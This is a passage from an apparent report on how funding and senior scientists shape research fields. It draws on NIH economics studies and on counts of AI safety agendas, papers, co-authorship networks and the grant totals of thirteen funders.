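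A few rejections did leave a record. In the mid-1930s the biochemist Joseph Needham, the embryologist C. H. Waddington and other members of the organicists' discussion club sought Rockefeller money for an institute at Cambridge that would study biological form using mathematics, physics and chemistry. The proposal was close to what Weaver said he wanted, but the foundation declined to fund it and the institute never opened. Needham later turned to the history of Chinese science. Historians know about the refusal partly because he and Waddington became famous for other work.

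## Statistical studies of how funding and senior scientists steer research

Economists have come closest to that fairer study in American biomedicine, where the NIH keeps records of both the scientists it funds and those it turns down. Biomedicine also resembles AI safety in that most of its academic researchers rely on one agency for most of their funding. A statistical study can cover thousands of people, including many whom no historian would write about. Almost none of these studies is a true experiment, so the reliability of each depends on how good its comparison group is.

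### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics. If they followed money easily, a dominant funder could reshape a field within a few years, and could undo any damage just as quickly by changing its mind. Myers studied NIH competitions that each set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He measured how close each topic was to scientists' earlier work and recorded who applied. If scientists enter competitions on unfamiliar topics only when much more money is on offer, the extra money gives a rough price for changing direction.

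A scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing their research by 30 per cent, according to Myers's own summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). That is more than any of the NIH's common grants pays, and more than the whole budget of a typical competition in the study. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds. Myers considered a change of that size qualitatively small.

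The topic of a competition mattered far more than the money when scientists decided whether to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Myers also studied how the funding affected the winners. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years.

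Myers inferred the $4 million from scientists' decisions to apply, so the figure depends on his model of how they weigh a possible grant against the trouble of changing course. Changes of 30 per cent are common in his data, which suggests that scientists often have other reasons to change course, such as an unexpected result. The scientists who pursued targeted grants also seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the extra cost.

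Even if the true figure is half as large, it is a problem for models like Kitcher's, in which chemists can change theories very quickly, and it supports Viola's view that retraining is a serious obstacle. A funder that wants more work on an agenda will mostly get it from people who were already close to that agenda, or from newcomers who have not yet specialised. This makes Holman and Bruner's mechanism, in which a company changes a field by choosing whom to fund, more plausible than the explanation that researchers adjust their beliefs to suit the funder.

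### Longer grants and riskier work

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant, put almost all his effort into the third project, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

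Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether more forgiving funding produces more research of this kind. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American organisation, funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years and renews them at least once. Its first review is fairly lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding while they look for another source. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and funds a project that the applicant has planned in advance.

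The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's scientists before appointment, and compared how each group's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The institute's scientists also moved further from their earlier topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

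The institute's scientists also published about a third more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had published before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues put some weight on this result. A funder that only picked talented people would not obviously get more failures. But the result is weaker evidence of exploration than the shift in topics, because the scientists published more papers of every kind, so the share that flopped probably changed little.

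The study's main weakness is that the institute chose its scientists carefully and the economists had no data on the runners-up. The scientists it appointed were already ahead, with a median of five papers in the top 1 per cent before appointment, against three for the prize winners. The weighting adjusts for differences like this one, but not for a jury's private sense that a scientist is about to do something new. The institute's scientists also had much more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

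The study is mainly evidence about how scientists choose their agendas. On that question it gives moderate support to long, forgiving grants, but it provides no evidence that such grants are more efficient. When the institute's scientists applied to the NIH, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than those of the prize winners. This fits the bias towards familiar work in Avin's simulated peer review, although people with secure funding may also write less careful applications.

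The two groups' output was almost the same for about three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five. A funder that assessed the programme at the end of a typical three-year grant would have concluded that it had no effect.

### Who enters when a leading scientist dies

Senior scientists can also narrow a field, even if they have no money to give out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) took the title of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each recent paper from a dead scientist's laboratory, they used software to collect other papers on similar subjects, by any author, and treated each collection as a subfield. They compared the resulting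 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everybody else rose by about 9 per cent. The increase was largest among the most-cited 1 per cent of papers, where non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more. They published no more of the least-cited papers. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from outside it.

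Deaths make a good natural experiment because a scientist's illness or accident has little to do with whether outsiders are about to become interested in the subject. The two groups of subfields followed similar trends before the deaths, and Azoulay and colleagues also find the result when they look only at sudden deaths.

Why outsiders had stayed away is less clear. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked anybody directly. The economists think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited scientists and 4 per cent in those of the others. Friends and colleagues also mattered after the death. The table divides the subfields of the more highly cited scientists at the median of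 each characteristic.

| Characteristic of the subfield | Change in papers by non-collaborators: low | Change in papers by non-collaborators: high |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of its papers to one another | +22% | +7% |
| Tendency of its authors to work in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Former co-authors' share of its NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| Number of former co-authors on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |

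These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, since subfields with powerful insiders may differ in other ways. The 8 per cent fall is also too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Still, the comparisons all point in the same direction and give some statistical support to Crane's idea of an invisible college that controls who comes in.

Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to the entry of outsiders. The NIH was the main funder before and after each death, so the subfields opened to outsiders without any change in the concentration of funding. The number of funders therefore cannot be the only thing that determines whether outsiders get a hearing.

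The result and Zollman's models can both be right, although they appear to clash. In those models, stubborn scientists help the community by continuing to test an unpopular option. A famous scientist may keep alive an agenda that others would have abandoned, while discouraging anyone with different methods from joining it. Several AI safety agendas are each still led by one or two well-known founders, who could be having both effects.

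Science does not necessarily gain when a leader dies. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so at least some of their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. The economists also suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is very young, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's results. The subfields were also small, averaging about 76 papers at the time of the death, so the effect on who publishes may not carry over to a whole research agenda.

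### Independent groups and reliable results

Plurality is useful only if the groups provide separate evidence. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested this on 51,292 claims, published in 3,363 articles, about how a drug or other chemical affects a particular gene. The researchers checked the claims against a large programme of automated experiments that measured many such effects in a standard way.

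Claims from a single paper matched the automated results 19 per cent more often than expected by chance. For claims from several papers, the figure was about 45 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. Among claims with at least two published findings, Danchev and colleagues found that those from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods, matched the automated results less often than those from separate teams with varied methods. Ten papers by overlapping groups of authors may therefore be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

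The finding may not mean that independence makes results more reliable. Laboratories with no connection to the original authors may prefer to follow up effects that already look strong and general, so reliable claims may attract independent teams. The automated experiments are also an imperfect standard, because a chemical can affect a gene in one kind of cell but not in another.

Even so, the result agrees with the formal models on the value of separate groups. Zollman's groups stay different partly because they see less of one another's results. But the drug researchers could read one another's papers, and the reliable communities differed from the rest in having separate people and varied methods. A field may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of independence without keeping its results secret.

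In comments included in the announcement by eLife, the journal that published the study, Danchev called for policies that promote decentralised collaboration in which the same people do not always work together. Researchers could not yet run a similar test on AI safety, because studying which claims replicate requires many replication attempts, and Navaie's small sample contained none.

### Large grants or many small ones

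Policy-makers have long argued about whether to concentrate research funding on a few elite scientists or spread it more widely. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) screened 3,567 articles on the subject and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments in them favoured spreading the money. Many of the empirical studies also found that performance per dollar stopped rising, or fell, once grants passed a certain size.

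*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared how much money 12,720 researchers in Quebec received over fifteen years with how many papers they published and how often others cited them. Both measures rose more slowly than funding, and the researchers with the most money did not stand out on either measure.

This fits the diminishing returns in Kitcher's model. But averages like these can obscure the fact that some projects need a minimum level of funding. A laboratory that cannot afford its main instrument produces nothing, even though small grants may be efficient elsewhere.

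None of these comparisons uses randomly assigned grants. Funders try to give the largest grants to the best researchers. This should make large grants look better than they are, which makes their disappointing returns more striking. But large grants also often go to expensive kinds of research, which makes them look worse. Measures of success are also crude. In Times Higher Education's *Concentrate cash, dilute impact, scientists warn*, Kieron Flanagan, a science policy lecturer at Manchester, called one such finding "plausible" despite its "narrow" definition of impact. He suspected that arguments for concentration partly reflect the self-interest of elite researchers, who have the largest say in funding decisions.

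Concentrated funding can also sustain itself. Katz and Matter (2017) found that the NIH had distributed its money more unequally since the 1980s, and that investigators who began with a lot of funding tended to stay near the top. They also found that the usual measures of scientific success closely track funding. A funder that relies on those measures will tend to keep funding the people it chose before.

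More money does not always bring more adventurous research. When the NIH's budget rose by billions of dollars, scientists published 14 per cent fewer papers, according to a working paper by Lerchenmueller (2018), *Does more money lead to more innovation?*. He argues that the extra money led them towards safer, more average projects. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also had more money, but they explored more, probably because the institute's terms made failure less dangerous. One working paper and one study with a selection problem are not enough to confirm this explanation.

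The literature on grant size concerns concentration among recipients, whereas the dispute in AI safety is mostly about concentration among funders. The two can vary independently. A single grant-maker could make 500 small grants, and ten grant-makers could all support the same three organisations. The studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed suggest that many of Coefficient Giving's grants should be fairly small, but they can't show whether a second large grant-maker would improve the field.

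### AI tools and the range of topics

A field can also narrow because of the tools its members use. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI, including early machine-learning methods as well as chatbots. The 41.3 million papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

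Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower. The researchers measured this by mapping papers so that similar ones sat close together, then seeing how much of the map they covered. Papers that built on the same earlier work also engaged with one another 22 per cent less. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without responding to one another.

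The two findings deserve different amounts of trust. Ambitious, well-funded scientists were probably quicker to take up AI, so the tools may account for only part of the gap in output and careers. The narrowing is harder to explain that way, but 5 per cent is a small change. Distance on a map of topics is also a poor measure of disagreement, because two papers on opposite sides of a dispute can use nearly the same words.

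A likely cause is that AI helps most where there is already plenty of data. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* suggests creating incentives for work in areas with little data. In the formal models' terms, each scientist gains by moving to the crowded part of the landscape. A central funder could worsen this crowding by rewarding output, or correct it by paying for work that the tools do not yet make easy.

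Hao and colleagues did not include computer science, where most technical AI safety research belongs, and much of the period they studied came before general-purpose chatbots. If the pattern holds in AI safety, it would favour agendas with many measurable results, such as testing how models behave. More capable tools could weaken the pattern by helping with mathematical and conceptual work that has little data to learn from.

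### How far the results apply to AI safety

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the life sciences, and most of it from the United States. Changing topic costs biologists so much largely because they train for many years in particular techniques and run laboratories full of specialised equipment. A programmer who moves from interpretability to testing models for dangerous abilities needs less new equipment, so $4 million is probably far too high for AI safety. Moving from proofs about idealised agents to experiments on trained networks would be harder, mainly because it requires different skills.

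The subfields in these studies also had their own accepted methods and journals. A newcomer to yeast genetics knows what a good result looks like, even if a famous scientist's presence is discouraging. In AI safety, a newcomer may have to persuade people that the question itself makes sense. Outsiders could find the field easier to enter, because there are fewer established experts to defer to, or harder, because there is no agreed test they can pass.

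Because the NIH spends public money, it has to spread grants across many institutions and defend its decisions to Congress, so judging individual projects suits it better than backing people on trust. Private philanthropists have no such duty, so the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a closer model for Coefficient Giving. But the institute chose researchers who already had university posts and a record of success. Many AI safety researchers have neither, so a grant that tolerates failure would be riskier for the funder, and losing it would be worse for the researcher.

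The most serious limitation is the use of citations to measure success. How often a paper is cited depends partly on how many researchers there are to use it. In the life sciences, a paper from 2000 needed 57 citations by early 2008 to reach the top 5 per cent. An agenda with twenty active researchers would struggle to produce a paper like that even if it were right, whereas a popular but mistaken agenda could produce dozens.

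## What AI safety researchers work on: counts of agendas, papers and co-authors

Many AI safety agendas are small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives staff estimates for 63 agendas. Of these, 26 have at most twenty people, including 18 with at most ten. The review is the most detailed list of what the field works on, and it suggests great variety. A study of conference papers suggests a much narrower field, in which three kinds of work account for nearly three-quarters of the output. Both can be right, because the review counts agendas and the study counts papers.

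### How Arb Research counts agendas

The 2025 review covers the year to 30 November. According to its *Methodology*, the compilers collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv whose title or abstract mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts about AI from LessWrong and everything on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for alignment research. This gave them about 3,300 candidate links. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones and suggested a category for the rest, but it made systematic omissions, so the compilers went through the remaining links by hand. The review includes about 800 links.

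The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, compared with one hour for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and they admit that they specialise in almost none of the subjects. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the compilers then asked fifty technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The compilers define an agenda as a set of papers with similar methods, similar aims or the same circle of leaders and collaborators. Anthropic's work on circuits (small mechanisms inside a network) easily meets this loose standard, but so does iterative alignment, which *Methodology* calls "leaderless and unselfconscious". A few entries, such as "Other interpretability", hold leftover papers.

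The published list has 74 agendas, not counting the separate entries for companies. The table groups them as the review does. Some papers appear under more than one agenda.

| Group | Agendas | Papers and posts listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and monitoring a model's behaviour without looking inside it ("black-box") | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability ("white-box") | 14 | 202 | 26% |
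| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Staff are spread even less evenly than papers. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", because it includes the companies' teams that adjust models after their initial training. It estimates that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms in full. The eight theory agendas with a staff estimate have 14 to 73 people in total, with some people counted twice.

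These ranges are wide because the compilers were guessing from public information. For example, the estimate for control, the study of how to get useful work out of a system that may be trying to sabotage its overseers, is 5 to 50. Even allowing for any plausible error, the theory agendas are smaller than the interpretability ones.

The compilers also guessed how hard each agenda expects alignment to be. They rated 25 as suited to an average case, 19 to a pessimistic case and 18 to a worst case, and left 12 unrated. Control is a worst-case agenda because it assumes that the model is hostile, while the filters that companies put around a chatbot are average-case. Average-case agendas account for 42 per cent of the listed papers and posts, and worst-case agendas for 23 per cent. Although these ratings are one team's reading of what other researchers assume, they are better evidence of plurality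 than the count of 74 agendas, because people who plan for a hostile system disagree about substance with people who expect a mostly cooperative one.

The review also leaves out some of the field's sharpest disagreements. It excludes policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities, so the campaign to halt development is not among the 74. The compilers looked for early-stage ideas that are hard to describe, but say they mostly failed to capture them.

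Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, which would have taken the 2025 total to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The categories changed too. The main division was between controlling models and understanding them in 2024, and between black-box and white-box methods in 2025. The compilers grouped work less by its charismatic leaders and more by type of solution, gave evaluations their own section, and added sections on subjects such as training a model's character. An agenda could therefore disappear from the list because its founder no longer had a separate heading, even if everyone involved was still working on it.

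The review is still valuable for studying plurality because it keeps a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive and a list of organisations that published nothing during the year. Historians of other fields have rarely had such a record of failed agendas.

### Three kinds of work at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* analysed 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model picked out possible safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and a second model kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least one of the main goals. The study's main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 abstracts mention race, and none names a Black community.

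Interpretability accounts for 35 per cent of the safety papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave, accounts for 19 per cent. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, accounts for 18 per cent. Together these three make up 72 per cent. Interpretability leads partly because general insight into how models reason counts as safety research under the study's rules, even if it concerns toy models.

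The evidence in these papers is more uniform than their topics. About 94 per cent rely on automated measurements, such as a benchmark score. Only about 1 per cent study people, 0.8 per cent draw on evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 per cent audit a system. The models were given only abstracts, so they would miss a small user study mentioned only in the body of a paper. But the same method found studies of people in about 10 per cent of ethics papers, so the difference between the fields is probably real. Safety researchers who disagree about a model can run the same tests on it, but if those tests mislead them about what happens when people use the model, the error will affect many agendas at once.

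Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. With growth this fast, an agenda's share can fall even if its number of papers doesn't. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers to 0.6 per cent, but its count at these conferences went from six papers to seven or eight while the field grew 38-fold. Its smaller share doesn't mean that its researchers gave up on it. Newcomers mostly chose other agendas, for reasons that can't be determined from the counts.

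### Why the counts disagree

*AI Safety for Everyone* found a literature that looks much broader. The researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, which are faulty or unusual data that make a system less accurate. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included papers on machines that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk.

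Much of this breadth comes from the word "robust". Under this definition, an engineer who wants a classifier to cope with mislabelled photographs is doing safety research, though such engineers often wouldn't see their work that way. The definition is defensible because bad data does cause accidents, but it makes the sample a poor guide to whether people who worry about dangerous AI have several ways of tackling the problem.

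*Whose Safety?* tests how much definitions matter by comparing its classifications of 4,317 papers with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which uses a broad definition of safety. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as ethics, but on only 27 per cent of the 1,882 it had classed as safety. *Whose Safety?* put 31 per cent of those 1,882 under reliability and explanation, 32 per cent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

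The two samples also cover largely different periods. The search for *AI Safety for Everyone* closed on 1 November 2023, while 85 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* come from 2024 and 2025. The older sample therefore mostly describes the field before chatbots became its main object of study, when a larger share of the research was on robots and game-playing agents that learn by trial and error.

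Another cause is where researchers publish. *AI Safety for Everyone* excludes forum posts, and *Whose Safety?* excludes preprints and workshop papers too, whereas Arb Research looked for both. The table compares six years of conference papers with one year of the Shallow Review, and the categories match only roughly.

| Kind of work | Conference papers, 2020–2025 (*Whose Safety?*) | Papers and posts, one year (Arb Research) |
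|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 202 (26%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 57 (7%) |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 37 (2%) | 65 (8%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 20 (3%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 22 (3%) |

The ten conferences published two papers mainly about control in six years, while Arb Research found 22 pieces of work on it in a single year. Some of the gap comes from how papers were classified, because *Whose Safety?* gives each paper one main subject and a control paper can easily look like red-teaming. The rest suggests that research on the agendas most concerned with hostile systems mainly appears outside the main conferences. Someone who judged the field by its conference papers would therefore miss much of its disagreement, but would overestimate how many people are on the unusual side of each dispute if they relied on the forums instead, because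 a post by one person counts as much there as a paper by twenty.

### How 31 agendas can amount to three

The choice of what to count also matters. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 24 working on each of three agendas and the other 28 each pursuing a separate agenda alone. A list of agendas would have 31 entries and suggest great variety, but a count of people would show 72 per cent of them working on three agendas. If an agenda needs at least five people for a proper test, as in one of Kitcher's examples, only those three have enough people.

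Suppose the person who keeps the list splits one of the large agendas into twelve small ones, with two people in each. The list grows to 42 entries, and the share of people working on the three largest falls from 72 per cent to 50, even though nobody has changed jobs.

The two main counts of AI safety research differ in how finely they divide the field. *Whose Safety?* treats interpretability as one subject, while Arb Research's Shallow Review divides it into 14 agendas. The three largest entries in the Shallow Review are red-teaming, sparse coding (which breaks a network's activity down into recognisable concepts) and tests of what models can do. Together they account for only 17 per cent of the listed work.

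Both divisions can misrepresent how much researchers disagree. People who want to reverse-engineer a whole network and people who want light tools for a particular problem have different ideas of what would make a model safe, so putting them under one heading hides a real dispute. But separately listing two groups whose techniques for reading the same model's activity differ only slightly exaggerates their disagreement. Headings also take time to reflect changes in the field. Sparse coding still had 44 papers and posts in the year that a Google DeepMind team gave it lower priority after disappointing results.

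AI safety's larger agendas do fairly well by the stricter standard of plurality, which requires each agenda to have enough people for a real test. Reverse engineering, safeguards around deployed models and tests for dangerous abilities each have dozens of people or more, and they rest on different views of what could go wrong. The 18 agendas with at most ten people do worse by this standard, and they include most of the theory and several of the proposals for systems of many AIs. Ten people may be plenty for a mathematical question, but they are very few for an agenda that has to develop a theory and then show that it works on a large model. A single grant-maker's decision could also remove half of those ten people.

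### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

*Mind the Gap!* examines who works with whom. It uses keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It calls a paper "pure" if it matches only safety keywords or only ethics keywords, and labels authors by adding up their papers. It then draws a network linking people who have written a paper together.

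Most collaborations (83.1 per cent) stay within one camp, well above what chance would produce. If authors who worked purely on one side had chosen partners from both sides at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a camp.

However, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the sample had a mixed record. With about half the authors in neither camp, the finding that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same camp probably applies only to authors who belonged to one. The mixed label is also imprecise. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an author could be labelled mixed for using two words that mean nearly the same thing.

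The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered this figure only to 52.9 per cent, which weakens the evidence that a few people hold the two camps together. Most co-authorship networks have a few very prolific people at the centre, and removing them would disconnect almost any two groups.

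Distances in the network also suggest that safety and ethics researchers are moderately separated. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels are random. Within ethics, the figure is only 15.0 per cent, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, mainly because the safety network is so dense.

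*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* looks at what AI safety and AI ethics papers say about each other's field, and by this measure the gap is much wider. The study used a language model to score nearly all of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, from 1 to 4 on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. The researchers classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers scored high on both measures, which the study calls critical bridging. Another 72 combined ideas without much engagement. A further 32 engaged with the other field in order to reject it, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

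The 95.4 per cent figure is easy to misread because the study describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, while the scores record only that a paper did not discuss them. A paper on detecting faulty sensor readings counts as disengaged even though it had no reason to mention discrimination. Without a baseline from other neighbouring fields, we cannot tell whether 95 per cent is unusual. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own ratings.

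Together, the two studies suggest that researchers move between the two fields more often than they combine them. About half of repeat authors have used both vocabularies, but fewer than 2 per cent of papers seriously bring the fields together. A researcher can publish on fairness one year and on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) the next without comparing the assumptions behind the two papers.

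### Problems the two fields could share

*Bridging the Gap* proposes five subjects on which safety and ethics researchers could work together:

- what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish;
- how safeguards designed for one purpose interfere with those designed for another;
- how to govern models that anyone can download;
- whether many AI systems that are individually safe remain safe together;
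- how public oversight could counter the pressure on companies to race.

The second looks the most promising, because some problems already need both fields. Methods that make a model's language less toxic can also make it treat marginalised groups worse. *Whose Safety?* found several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harm people of colour, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers published these findings as ethics, although the harms are side effects of safety measures. The two fields could study such conflicts without first agreeing on whether discrimination or extinction matters more, but they have hardly begun. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

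Work on what tests can establish would be easier to start, since ethics and safety researchers already share the complaint that tests may not measure what they are meant to. Ethics researchers object that many benchmarks do not define what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a statement may be detecting something simpler, such as the word "not". Better standards for tests would also help rival agendas within safety, which need tests that they can fail.

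The other three proposals have less support. Only six papers in the study address the combined safety of many systems from both fields' perspectives, although Arb Research lists 62 pieces of work in its section on such systems, so the safety side has people who could contribute. The dispute over downloadable models is largely about who should hold power over the technology. Technical research could narrow the dispute by showing how much misuse these models make possible, but could not settle it. Public oversight is discussed in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics. This is surprising because ethics researchers audit AI systems far more often than safety researchers do, but the numbers are too small to draw a firm conclusion.

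*Mind the Gap!* suggests more ambitious changes, such as a shared benchmark that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Reporting the two results side by side would be useful, but combining them into one score would be risky, because someone would have to decide how to weigh fairness against security, and researchers in both fields would have to follow that weighting. Whitley's theory predicts that such a common standard would reduce the variety of approaches.

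The study also proposes joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Using reviewers from both fields is probably the better idea, because required co-authorship would make the fields less independent. Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs held up better when separate teams with different methods had supported them. A reviewer from the other field can ask an author to answer an objection without changing the research team. At present, 60 per cent of safety papers and 75 per cent of ethics papers never refer to the other field.

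## Who pays for AI safety research: the grant records

Much of the money behind AI safety research is hard to trace, although most of the papers are public. Coefficient Giving's online database, for example, omits the largest AI safety grant the organisation has ever made. The fullest overview of the field's funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, estimates what thirteen funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. By these estimates, the field's philanthropic funding more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, while Coefficient's share fell from about 72 per cent to 54 per cent.

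### Thirteen funders

| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker, mainly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 | 10.8% |
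| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund launched in 2026 | 0 | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 | 2.2% |
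| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | 0 | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Platform for public applications | 6 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 | 100% |

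The Herfindahl index of funder concentration fell from roughly 5,400 in 2025 to about 3,300 in 2026. Coefficient's share alone accounted for about 5,220 points in 2025 and 2,920 in 2026, while the other funders added about 190 in 2025 and 380 in 2026. Two funders of equal size would give an index of 5,000 and three would give 3,333, so funding went from slightly more concentrated than it would be with two equal funders to about as concentrated as it would be with three.

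The change looks much bigger for a researcher whom Coefficient has turned down. The other funders gave $157 million in 2025 and expect to give $852 million in 2026, more than five times as much. But most of that money is not open to general applications. The OpenAI Foundation takes no applications for AI safety work, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees themselves. The six that accept general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) expect to give about $142 million, and roughly $34 million of that comes from Moskovitz.

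Dollar shares are also a poor guide to how many people each funder supports. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200, whereas Coefficient's 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged $1.8 million. Someone who wants three months to try out an odd idea probably needs a small grant like BlueDot's. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot has taken over some of this work. Coefficient gave it $25.6 million for three years in 2025 and later handed over its own career grants programme, so these applicants now have a different grant-maker, but much of the money still comes from Coefficient.

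### How reliable the figures are

Several of the 2026 figures are little better than guesses. Manifund puts the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million because the foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of those grants. If we leave the foundation out, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 62 per cent and the index is about 4,160.

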